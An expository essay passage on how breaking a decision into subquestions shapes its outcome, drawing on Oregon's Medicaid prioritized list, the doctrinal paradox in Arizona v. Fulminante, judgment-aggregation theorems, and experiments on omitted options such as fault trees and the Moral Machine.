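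A low rank harms patients only if the treatment falls below the funding line. If the state had funded both tooth caps and appendectomies, their order would have been embarrassing but would have affected nobody. The commissioners acted before they knew where the line would fall.

Hadorn's explanation was the rule of rescue, the strong sense of duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, even at great expense. The formula did not account for this duty and counted preventing a death only as a large gain in health, which enough small gains could outweigh.

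### Categories first, then moves by hand

The commission dropped the formula and instead asked what kind of service each pair was. It sorted the pairs into 17 categories. Treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and lead to full recovery came first, so an appendectomy now started near the top regardless of its cost. Maternity care came second. Treatments that prevent death without full recovery, such as those for bacterial meningitis, came third. Treatments that make little or no difference, such as those for viral warts, came last.

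To rank the categories, each commissioner scored them from 1 to 10 for their value to society, their value to someone who might need the service, and whether they belonged in a basic package. The commissioners compared scores, revised them and then reordered some categories by discussion. They also drew on 12 public hearings and 47 community meetings, where about a thousand people had said what mattered to them in health care. The estimated health gain now set the order only within a category.

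The commissioners then went through the list line by line and moved items by hand. They estimated that they had moved about a quarter of the pairs. OTA compared the list before and after and found that nearly a quarter of the pairs had moved by at least 100 places. Medical treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, fell from 235th to 609th, while treatment for lice and scabies rose from 662nd to 434th. Hadorn notes in *Oregon Priority-Setting Process* that the final method did not directly consider cost. But the commissioners considered it when they moved items, and 15 of the 25 most expensive treatments fell by 100 places or more.

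A treatment's final position correlated strongly with its category (0.85) but only moderately with its estimated health gain (0.47), even though the panels and the telephone survey had been needed to estimate that gain. The estimates had some influence on the categories, because the commission used the clinicians' figures to decide, for example, which conditions counted as fatal. But much of the effort went into estimates that eleven people largely overrode in a few meetings.

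The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the legislature voted to raise Medicaid spending by 10 percent and set the coverage cutoff at number 587. At that cutoff, reordering the list by hand added 30 treatments to coverage and removed 30. At a cutoff of 500, it would have added 51 and removed 51. Far more treatments changed position than gained or lost coverage, and how much the reordering mattered to patients depended on the budget.

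### The federal refusal of 1992

Oregon needed a waiver of federal rules to go ahead. In August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it on the ground that the ranking discriminated against people with disabilities. His department wrote that the telephone survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities", because people without a disability tend to underrate life with one. OTA had found signs of this in Oregon's data. For 12 of the health states, people who had experienced the problem rated it as less bad than others did.

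Ranking treatments by cost per unit of health, using the survey weights, could disadvantage patients who are left with a disability. Suppose two operations cost the same and save the lives of two people of the same age, but one of them will need a wheelchair afterwards. Each year of that patient's life counts as 0.627, while each year of the other's counts as 1. A unit of health therefore costs about 60 percent more for the wheelchair user, and that operation ranks lower. The same weight favours treatments that prevent or cure a disability, because it makes their health gain larger. By 1992 the commission no longer ranked by cost per unit, but it still used the survey weights within categories and placed life-saving treatment with full recovery above life-saving treatment without it.

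Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had a real but limited effect. The department answered by citing the state's own analysis, which showed that if every survey weight were 0.5, more than 120 services would move by at least 30 places, and one would move by 161. The department also objected to particular rankings. A liver transplant for alcoholic cirrhosis ranked 690th, below the cutoff for coverage, while one for other cirrhosis ranked 366th, although the two have similar success rates.

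To win approval, the commission removed everything it had learned from the telephone survey. According to DiPrete and Coffman, federal lawyers would let it consider only whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The 1992 letter seems more permissive, since it mentions a wide range of lawful factors, so either the demands became stricter during the negotiations or DiPrete and Coffman remember them as stricter than they were. Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List Overview* dates the waiver to 19 March 1993.

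With most measures of health outcomes gone, the commissioners relied more on their own judgment. DiPrete and Coffman say that many of the public's values, including some from the survey, returned to the list this way. If so, the federal government removed a biased measurement but not the values behind it. Those values became harder for outsiders to check, whereas the commission could publish a weight of 0.373 for needing a wheelchair and an opponent could dispute it.

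### A bad question or bad numbers

Hadorn argued that better data could not have fixed the 1990 draft, because a ranking by cost-effectiveness leaves out the duty to rescue however accurate the estimates are. He had some stake in the matter, since the commission had considered his own classification system before it adapted Kaplan's scale. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) went further and called perfecting such a system "logically impossible", because nobody can measure relief from suffering against a partial recovery of movement. It added that Medicaid spent more on nursing homes than on anything else, which would make little sense if people wanted only cures and better functioning from medicine.

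The physician David Eddy took a position between the two sides. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to his review of the plan, summarises his position. He blamed errors in the cost data and loosely defined states of health, and he thought the commission had misapplied its method. But he also blamed the omission of important values, including the rule of rescue.

*Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) provides the best evidence that the data were at fault. It compared Oregon's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness and found that the 1990 draft, which was meant to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness, agreed with those estimates less than any later list did. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.08 for the 1990 draft. It was 0.39 for the 1991 list, which the commission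 drew up after giving up the formula, and about 0.25 for the next two lists.

The inputs had many flaws. The commission sorted costs into 14 ranges and assigned each treatment the midpoint of its range. More than a third of the people in the survey gave inconsistent answers, and on average they rated stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea about as bad as severe burns over large areas of the body. OTA's clinical reviewers checked a sample of 35 health gains and found 22 hard to justify. Small errors can change the ranking substantially. If the $40 treatment in the invented example cost $50, it would tie with the life-saving operation.

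OTA's ear example also looks doubtful, because 15 deaths in five years among 100 people with a chronic ear infection is startlingly high. If only one of the 15 would have died without surgery, and the other 14 would have been in perfect health, the gain falls from 0.241 to about 0.10 and the cost of a unit of health rises from $90 to about $215.

The strange rankings of 1990 are weak evidence that ranking by cost-effectiveness fails, because they came from inputs like these and nobody saw what the method would have produced from good data. But the invented example assumes perfect data, and many people would still reject the order it gives. So Hadorn can be right about the formula even if Tengs and colleagues are right about the 1990 list.

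Some of the supposed data errors were also badly chosen subquestions. The panels had to say how patients would be doing after five years. A sprained ankle heals by then with or without treatment, so relieving a month of pain counted for nothing, however carefully the panel answered. Kaplan's scale had an item for toothache and crooked teeth, but none of Oregon's 23 symptoms involved teeth, so a dentist describing the effects of thumb-sucking had to use a different symptom. One item combined fainting and coma. Kaplan's respondents in San Diego had taken off only 0.077 for spending most of the day in bed or in a chair, while Oregonians took off 0.560 for being in bed or in a wheelchair controlled by someone else. The two surveys described and combined the states differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a sevenfold difference is hard to attribute to a change in public opinion.

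If Hadorn is right, the Oregon case supports the framing claim, because accurate answers to the commission's questions would still have produced a ranking that its members could not accept. If the only problem was careless data, the quality of the solvers mattered more. The commission's repair does not clearly support either explanation. The commission reused much of the survey and the clinicians' estimates, added the question about categories, and changed how it combined the answers. Much of the influence on the result therefore came from recombination, including the final moves by hand. The commission also merged pairs and revised estimates between the two lists, so the record does not allow a clean comparison.

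The commissioners did not need specialist medical knowledge to see that the draft was wrong, since doctors and lay members agreed about it. They did need to see the whole list, which the specialist panels had not seen when they made their estimates, and to care whether people died for lack of an operation. This kind of broad understanding is not rare. The commissioners used it only after the answers had come in, rather than when they chose the questions. Once they had seen the problem, they dealt with much of it through a short rule that put life-saving treatments first. Somebody had to notice that this rule was missing, although a clerk could then apply it.

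### The list since 2006

In 2006 the commission replaced that rule and ranked all the treatments again, using nine weighted categories. Maternity and newborn care got a weight of 100, prevention 95 and the management of chronic disease 75. Treatment of fatal conditions got 40 and came sixth. The commission also scored treatments on suffering, effects on other people and how well they work, and used cost only to break ties. The same commission, under much the same law, had first put rescue at the top and later put prevention well above it, and neither order was a mistake. Even so, DiPrete and Coffman expected the set of unfunded treatments to stay virtually the same if the budget did. By their account, the funded treatments already made up about 90 percent of the cost of the whole list.

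The argument over disability also continued. The Health Evidence Review Commission (2022), which had taken over the list, considered a proposal not to use QALYs in the scores for ranking treatments. Terdal wrote in 2024 in support of a bill that would ban using QALYs for ranking.

The list is still in force in December 2026, but it is about to lose its function. Oregon Health Authority's *Biennial & Other Reports to Governor and Legislature* lists lines 1 to 470 as funded for 2026, subject to federal approval. When the federal government renewed Oregon's waiver in 2022, it set the part that covers the list to end on 1 January 2027. The Oregon Health Authority (2026) told legislators that from then on the state may not rank services on a single list and use a funding line to deny treatment. *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List* (2025), from COHO, an association of health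 plans, describes a campaign to keep the list and notes that state officials had first said it would continue under another legal arrangement.

Under the new system, federal categories will determine which benefits Oregon must cover and which are optional. In the mandatory categories, the state will pay for every medically necessary service, without ranking it against other treatments. The Oregon Health Authority says that members will keep their current services, unless new evidence shows one to be harmful or ineffective, and will gain treatment for more conditions, such as fibromyalgia.

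## How the choice of issues decided Arizona v. Fulminante

Oregon's commissioners could change their ranking by changing the weights or moving treatments by hand. Judges have less freedom at the recombination stage, because legal rules fix which set of answers leads to which outcome. Even so, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), Oreste Fulminante got a new trial because of how the justices combined their votes on three issues, although five of the nine each held views that implied upholding his conviction.

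In 1982 someone shot Fulminante's 11-year-old stepdaughter and left her body in the Arizona desert. Police suspected him but had too little evidence to charge him. A year later, while in a federal prison in New York for a firearms offence, he befriended Anthony Sarivola, a fellow inmate and paid FBI informant. Sarivola said he knew that other prisoners were treating Fulminante roughly because of a rumour that he had killed a child, and offered to protect him in return for the truth. Fulminante then told him that he had killed the girl. Sarivola's fiancée, Donna, said Fulminante also confessed to her after his release. An Arizona jury heard both confessions and convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death.

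The Arizona Supreme Court held that Sarivola had coerced the first confession. It initially let the conviction stand because the second confession seemed to be enough evidence. It then decided that federal precedent did not allow this reasoning for coerced confessions, and ordered a new trial without the first confession. The state took the case to the US Supreme Court.

### Nine justices and three issues

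The justices had to decide whether Sarivola had coerced the confession and whether using a coerced confession at trial can ever be a "harmless error", one that needs no new trial because it did not contribute to the verdict. If it can, they also had to decide whether the state had shown beyond a reasonable doubt that the error in this case was harmless. Fulminante would get a new trial if the confession was coerced and using it either could never be harmless or was not harmless in his case.

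Reasonable people could disagree about the answers. Justice Byron White, who wrote for the majority on coercion, called that issue "a close one" but thought that fear of violence had made Fulminante talk. Chief Justice William Rehnquist pointed out that Fulminante had formally agreed that he never told Anthony Sarivola he was afraid or asked him for protection. Rehnquist also thought the second confession, to Donna, made the first one harmless. White replied that the jury might have believed Donna only because her story matched Anthony's. Donna said that Fulminante, whom she had just met, described the murder in answer to a casual question, and Anthony did not mention this to the authorities for more than a year.

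| Justice | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | Result implied by own views | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Yes | No | No | New trial | New trial |
| Marshall | Yes | No | No | New trial | New trial |
| Blackmun | Yes | No | No | New trial | New trial |
| Stevens | Yes | No | No | New trial | New trial |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands | Conviction stands |
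| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | Conviction stands | New trial |
| Souter | No | Yes | No view given | Conviction stands | Conviction stands |
| Rehnquist | No | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands | Conviction stands |
| O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | Conviction stands | Conviction stands |
| **Majority** | **Yes, 5–4** | **Yes, 5–4** | **No, 5–3** | **Conviction stands, 5–4** | **New trial, 5–4** |

Justice Anthony Kennedy cast the deciding vote. He thought that the confession had not been coerced and that the trial judge had been right to admit it. But five colleagues disagreed, and he accepted their finding so that the Arizona court would have "a clear mandate" in a capital case. He then agreed with White that the confession had probably influenced the jury too much for the error to be harmless. White and the three justices who joined him also deferred to a majority, though this did not change their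 votes. They believed that admitting a coerced confession can never be harmless, but because a majority had held that it could be, they considered whether it was harmless in this case.

Votes like Kennedy's were very rare. In *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, the legal scholar Rogers (1996) looked at more than 150 earlier Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have voted, as Kennedy did, against the result of his or her own reasoning. Only two justices had done so, both in a single case in 1971, before White did in 1989 and Kennedy in 1991.

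The same views give the opposite result if the case is split differently. Under the same legal rule as before, Fulminante should get a new trial if at least one of two grounds holds. Both grounds include the claim that the jury heard a coerced confession. The first adds that this always requires a new trial, and the second adds that the confession might have contributed to the verdict. White and his three allies accept both grounds. Antonin Scalia rejects both because he thinks the error was excusable and harmless, and the other four reject both because they see no coercion. Each ground loses by five votes to four, so the conviction stands.

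The justices' views are the same under either list of questions, and neither list omits anything relevant. Courts have a good reason to ask first whether there was an error and then whether it mattered, since judges in later cases need clear guidance on each question. But that reason has little to do with whether Fulminante deserved a new trial.

### The doctrinal paradox

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, call this conflict the doctrinal paradox. In the simplest version, three judges decide a breach-of-contract claim. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

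| Judge | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Under a premise-based procedure, which lawyers call issue voting, the judges vote on each issue and derive the outcome from the majority answers, so the defendant loses. Under a conclusion-based procedure, or outcome voting, each judge decides the outcome and the court counts those votes, so the defendant wins.

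A court that votes by issue can give reasons that lead to its decision, and readers can inspect them. *Wild voting paradox case in the 3rd Circuit*, a post by the law professor David Post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes an antitrust case in which Judge Thomas Ambro took this view. A majority held that the plaintiff had the right to sue, and a different majority held that the defendant had no immunity. Ambro thought the plaintiff had no right to sue and would have ruled for the defendant if he were deciding alone. But he accepted his colleagues' view on that issue and voted for the plaintiff, arguing that a court's reasoning should support its judgment. Post and his colleague Steven Salop had earlier argued that outcome voting leaves lower courts without guidance and makes precedent incoherent.

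*The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (Cohen, 2010) gives an example of that incoherence. In 1998 the Supreme Court considered a law that made a company pay for retired miners' health care, although it had left the coal business in 1965. Four justices thought the law took the company's property unconstitutionally. Kennedy disagreed, but thought it violated the right to due process. By Cohen's count, eight justices rejected the due process argument and five rejected the property argument, yet the company won five to four. This time Kennedy voted for the outcome his own reasoning supported. If he had deferred to his colleagues on due process, as he had on coercion in 1991, the company would have lost.

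The argument for outcome voting is that a court should reach the result that most of its members think is right. Judge Morton Greenberg, who dissented from Ambro's approach, wrote that "two out of three is a majority". Issue voting can produce a decision that everybody opposes. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the philosophers List and Pettit (2002) describe three workers who own a company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can all bear the loss. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one and the workers buy a device that none of them thinks they should buy.

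Rogers objected to Kennedy's vote. He argued that the Court writes opinions because its members are supposed to be reasoned decision makers, and that a justice who votes against the result of his own reasoning undermines that claim. Ambro appealed to much the same ideal, but he wanted the court's published reasoning to be consistent, while Rogers wanted each judge's reasoning to be consistent, and in these cases a court cannot achieve both.

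Kornhauser and Sager thought that neither method was always better. They proposed that judges who meet the paradox discuss it and then take a "metavote" on which method to use. Rich and Knowlton (2025), in *Courts as Multivocal Group Agents*, explain that Kornhauser and Sager's later article, *The Many as One* (2004), distinguished two kinds of task. Members' conclusions matter more than their reasons when a group wants to combine preferences, but their reasons matter more when it is trying to find out what is true. This is sensible advice, but judges often do both at once. Also, by the time they take a metavote, the judges know which method favours whom. In *Fulminante*, the five justices whose own views favoured the conviction could have upheld it by choosing outcome voting.

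### The List and Pettit theorem

The paradox shows that majority voting on every issue and on the outcome can give contradictory answers. List and Pettit proved that many other voting rules have the same defect. Suppose a group of n ≥ 2 people considers a list X of propositions that contains at least P, Q, P ∧ Q ("P and Q") and the negation of each (¬P and so on). Let Jᵢ be the set of propositions that person i accepts. A rule F takes everyone's sets and returns the group's set, J = F(J₁, …, Jₙ). List and Pettit assume that each person's set is rational, meaning complete, consistent and deductively closed. They then look for a rule that meets six conditions.

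| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of rational individual views | F is defined for every (J₁, …, Jₙ) in which each Jᵢ is rational |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which views | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(J_σ(1), …, J_σ(n)) for every reordering σ of the people |
| Systematicity | The answer on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for all propositions | There is one function f such that p ∈ J exactly when f(v₁(p), …, vₙ(p)) = 1, where vᵢ(p) is 1 if p ∈ Jᵢ and 0 if not |
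| Completeness | The group accepts every proposition or its negation | For every p in X, p ∈ J or ¬p ∈ J |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both | For no p in X are both p ∈ J and ¬p ∈ J |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts | If J entails p, and p is in X, then p ∈ J |

The theorem is that no rule meets all six. The proof starts by combining anonymity with systematicity. If it makes no difference who accepts a proposition or which proposition it is, only the number of people who accept it can matter, so two propositions with equal support must get the same answer.

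In a group of three people with the views of the contract judges, one accepts both P and Q, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. P, Q and ¬(P ∧ Q) then have two supporters each, so the group must accept all three or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because P and Q together entail P ∧ Q. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept P ∧ Q, since it has rejected the negation. But P ∧ Q entails P, which it has also rejected.

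The argument extends to any larger odd number by adding people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so their support stays equal. With an even number of people, it is enough to find views that split the group equally between P ∧ Q and its negation, because the rule must then accept both or neither. Since the proof doesn't assume majority voting, requiring two-thirds support or unanimity does not help a group meet all six conditions.

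### Ways out and their costs

A group can escape the theorem by giving up one of the conditions. It can give up universal domain if its members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are at one end and all the opponents at the other. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then always gives the views of the person in the middle, which are consistent. Discussion may bring people closer to such a pattern, but nobody can guarantee it. The justices in *Fulminante* could not have formed such a line, because Scalia agreed with White about coercion and with Rehnquist about harmlessness, while Kennedy did the reverse.

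Giving up anonymity means letting one person or a small committee decide, perhaps only when a paradox arises. Company directors often have this role. This arrangement keeps the group's views coherent but gives some members more say than others.

The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity because the group votes on some propositions and derives the rest, ignoring any majority view on the derived ones. Someone has to decide which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit found no independent way to identify them. A person who is confident that the defendant isn't liable might reasonably doubt that there was a breach for that reason, instead of reasoning from breach to liability.

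A group can also give up completeness by accepting only what a large majority supports. With k propositions, counting each with its negation as one, a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. For the three issues in *Fulminante* and the outcome, that means more than three-quarters, or at least seven of the nine justices. No answer got more than five votes, so this rule would have left all four questions open, including whether Fulminante would get a new trial, which the Court had to decide.

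List and Pettit consider it unattractive to give up consistency or deductive closure, because a group that contradicts itself, or ignores what follows from its own statements, can hardly act on them. Rich and Knowlton think courts are an exception. Many courts publish separate opinions, so lawyers can use the majority's answer on an issue in later cases even when the outcome did not follow from it. This reduces the damage to the law but does less for the defendant, who gets only one outcome.

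### Choosing the agenda

If the result depends on which propositions a group votes on, whoever sets the agenda can influence the result without changing anyone's mind. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) adapts an example from the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. In the adapted example, a committee of three has to decide whether to move the parliament, the government or both. Some members of the real parliament also wanted to keep the two in the same city.

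| Member | Move the parliament? | Move the government? | Keep them in one city? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The answers to any two of these questions determine the third. If the committee votes on the parliament and the government, both move to Berlin. If it votes on the parliament and on keeping them together, only the parliament moves. If it votes on the government and on keeping them together, only the government moves. Each plan is what one member wants, so a chair who chooses the two questions can decide which member's plan is adopted. Cariani and colleagues see no reason to treat any pair as more basic than the others.

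Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, gives a more devious example. The chair of a central bank wants his board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that two of the three members think they won't. He replaces that question with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth would make prices rise. One member answers yes to both. Another expects no growth but agrees that growth would make prices rise, and the third expects growth but doesn't think it would make prices rise. Each proposition passes by two votes to one, and together they imply that prices will rise.

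To prevent all such manipulation, a rule must make the group's answer on each proposition depend only on its members' answers on that proposition, since otherwise a chair could reverse that answer by adding or removing other propositions. The rule must also make the group respect anything that all its members' views imply, even if it isn't on the agenda. Dietrich proved that, for almost all agendas, the only rules that meet both requirements make one member a dictator. The exceptions are very small agendas and those whose propositions form a chain, such as "prices will rise by at most 2 percent" and "by at most 3 percent". Cariani and colleagues found that a group can make its decisions independent of the framing and still treat its members equally if it is allowed to leave some questions undecided.

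The wording of the questions can matter too. In two experiments, the psychologist Bonnefon found that people's preference between procedures could reverse when he framed the same judgments positively instead of negatively, and this greatly changed the group decisions they endorsed.

Voting by outcome does not solve the problem, because new issues can change the outcomes that members favour. Cohen points out that lawyers can often add the question of whether to overrule an earlier decision. Suppose three judges are hearing a claim that relies on a precedent. Two think the precedent covers the claim and one does not, so the claimant is winning. The defendant's lawyer then argues that the court should overrule the precedent, and one of those two agrees. The claimant now loses, although two of the three judges still think the precedent covers the claim, and two want to keep it. Cohen identified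 eleven Supreme Court cases of this kind, besides the roughly twenty voting paradoxes that other scholars had found. He advised lawyers to ask courts more often to overrule precedents, even when they have no hope of persuading a majority.

### Why the result does not carry over to one reasoner

The theorem applies only to groups of at least two people. With one person, the rule "accept whatever that person accepts" meets all six conditions. White on his own would have ordered a new trial, and Kennedy on his own would have upheld the conviction, whether they took the three issues in turn or considered the two grounds. The choice of issues changed the result because the justices disagreed and a rule combined their votes. *Fulminante* shows that recombining answers can affect the result, even when it uses only majority votes and logic. It is not evidence that choosing subquestions is hard for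 a single reasoner.

A single decomposer can still run into the same problem by asking several solvers each subquestion and accepting the majority answer. One person can make a similar mistake by rounding uncertain answers to yes or no. Someone who is 70 percent sure of each of two independent claims might accept both, but the chance that both are true is 49 percent. Keeping the probabilities until the end avoids this mistake. List and Pettit set this case aside because they treat judgments as all-or-nothing.

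By the three tests, the issues in *Fulminante* had a large influence, and listing them took modest ability. Both sides used the same three issues, which came from precedent and the Arizona court's two rulings, so a competent law student could probably have listed them. The value judgment lay more in choosing between a court whose reasons support its decision and a court that does what most of its members think is right. The theorem does not cover questions that nobody thought to ask, because it assumes that the answers to the premises are enough to settle the conclusion.

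## Experiments in which the question leaves something out

An incomplete list of subquestions does less harm if the people answering them notice what is missing, because someone can then add it before the answers are used to make a decision. Oregon's commissioners noticed, but the problem was unusually obvious because their draft ranked dental caps above surgery for ectopic pregnancy. Most incomplete lists produce answers that look sensible. Psychologists have tested whether people notice a gap when nothing looks wrong by removing part of a list and measuring how much the answers change.

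### A car that will not start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave college students a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how a system can fail. The tree showed why a car might not start. It had six main branches, with more specific causes below them, such as corroded battery terminals or a faulty starter motor, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". The students had to think of 100 trips delayed because the engine would not start, and estimate how many delays each branch caused. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment.

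One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. The researchers told everyone in the instructions that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which was why the tree had a branch for everything else.

Ignition systems fail just as often when the diagram leaves them out. A student who noticed the gap would count ignition failures under "all other problems", so that branch should grow by the share the first group gave to the missing branches. The table shows the average answers in percent.

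| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *What "all other problems" should have been* | – | *46.8* | *61.1* |

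In one shortened tree, the students assigned only about a sixth of the missing share to "all other problems", and in the other, just over a quarter. They assigned the rest to the causes still listed. A second study found the same pattern, and people with a shortened tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. So an incomplete list of dangers can distort both how people divide up a risk and how large they think it is.

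The experiment compares students' estimates with those of other students, not with data on how cars actually fail. The full tree must have left out some causes too, so the 7.8 percent that students assigned to everything missing from it may be too low. Or seeing "mischief" listed may have led students to overestimate how common it is. Both possibilities should concern anyone who decomposes a problem, because in either case the list changed the diagnosis.

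The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and 16 saw the one without the starting system, ignition and mischief. Mechanics who saw the full tree put 6.0 percent of failures under "all other problems". Those who saw the shorter tree should have put 44.1 percent there, but put only 21.5. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" as lay people, which seems harsh, because about two-fifths of the missing share moved to that branch, compared with a sixth when students saw the same tree. With groups this small the difference could be luck, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, although they too adjusted too little. Still, mechanics who saw the full tree attributed a quarter of all failures to the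 ignition, and it is odd that the others overlooked so much of that share when the ignition wasn't listed.

One rival explanation is that the categories were ambiguous. A student who thinks of bad wiring may put it under ignition if the tree has an ignition branch, and under the battery if it doesn't. Even the full tree listed cold weather twice, as a cause of a weak battery and of thick engine oil. If ambiguity explains the result, people do think of the missing causes but put them under other branches. Another possible explanation is that people trust the diagram and assume that whoever drew it would have included anything important.

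Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations against the original one, that people judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind. They observed how people thought up causes separately from how they sorted them into categories, and they varied how credible the story behind the tree was. Ease of recall was a broad threat to such estimates. Ambiguity in the categories made the estimates worse wherever the designers could not remove it. Trust in the diagram explained none of the shortfall, even though people had clear expectations of what a credible tree looks like.

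Misfiling a problem is nearly as bad as forgetting it for whoever combines the answers. Both errors make the figure for "all other problems" small, which suggests that the list was nearly complete.

Some omissions would not fit under any branch. Slovic and colleagues mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The systems were supposed to be independent, but the designers had not kept their control cables apart. Five specialists, each responsible for one system, could have answered correctly about their own systems without any of them considering a fire that could damage all five.

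### Objectives that people forget

Students may not know much about cars, but they should know what they want, and that is where values enter a decision. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to imagine they were choosing a business school again and to write down every objective that mattered to them. The students then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as "geographic location" and "availability of electives", ticked the relevant ones, and marked which of those matched something they had already written.

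The 62 students who completed the task properly ticked 13.6 objectives on average, of which 6.0 matched their own lists and 7.6 were new. When they ranked the objectives by importance, 71 percent had missed at least one of their top five. In a second study, 63 executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. More than a third had missed the one they ranked first.

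Those students were looking back at a choice they had already made, and they may have been in a hurry. The third study avoided both problems. Its 28 participants were choosing a summer internship at the time, and they had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder partway through. They still missed, on average, 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives that they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 and the ones they had listed themselves 7.4. They gave only 2.9 to a bogus objective the researchers had added, "allows me to mentor other employees", so they were not rating everything highly.

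The number of objectives people "missed" depends partly on how finely the master list divides them. The internship list had separate entries for improving one's résumé, becoming more attractive to employers and working at a respected company, so a student who wrote "get a good job" might be counted as missing some of these without having forgotten much. But students could match one of their own objectives to several entries, and Bond and colleagues thought they did so too generously. One student, for example, matched having a multicultural group of coworkers to meeting senior managers.

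A more serious worry is that a list can suggest new values as well as remind people of ones they already hold. Someone who has never cared about flexible hours may tick that entry because it sounds like something a sensible person would want, and the results would look the same as if they had cared about it but forgotten. The experiments also don't show that a fuller list would have led anyone to a different internship, and forgetting some objectives did no harm if they favoured the same employer as the remembered ones.

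These students understood their own lives about as well as anyone could, yet by their own later judgment they left out more than half of what mattered. This is some evidence against the idea that a good decomposer mainly needs general understanding. A printed list supplied what the students had missed. The researchers had compiled it by brainstorming and talking to former students or, for the internships, by pooling what the participants had written. Apparently a list drawn from many people can include things that one well-informed person misses, at least for a decision that many people face.

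People may need even less help than that. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) tested several ways of getting people to list more objectives. Giving them the names of categories raised the number of objectives without lowering their quality, and so did challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Other aids, such as showing sample objectives, helped less. The instructions for the car diagram had also contained a warning, but it was mild, and nobody had asked the students to look for what was missing.

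### Whom a driverless car should spare

Unlike the car diagram, the Moral Machine gave people no place to record a gap they noticed. This website asked the public how driverless cars should behave in unavoidable accidents. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions collected there from more than 2.3 million people. Each screen showed two outcomes, and the user had to click on one. In one example, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills three elderly people crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

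The accidents varied nine factors, including the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status. From the clicks, the team estimated how much each factor changed the chance that people would spare a character, averaged over everything else. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters had a 49-point advantage over old ones, equivalent to people saving the younger side about three times out of four. Preferences for saving women, fit people and people of high status were weaker.

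The preference for the young clashed with a 2017 German rule that forbids driverless cars from distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned policymakers who gave children no special status to expect a "strong backlash" when a car sacrificed children, though they did not say that governments had to follow public opinion.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the survey could hardly have found support for the German rule, because respondents could not choose it. They asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States simpler questions, one factor at a time. Roughly half had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Of those with only two options, 87.7 percent saved the women,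 but 97.9 percent of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the groups should have held much the same views. If so, at least 85 percent of people would both save women when forced to choose and say that a car should ignore sex. A forced choice can therefore produce near agreement on a distinction that hardly anyone wants a car to make. About 80 percent also chose the third option for age, and it was the most popular answer for every other factor except the number of victims.

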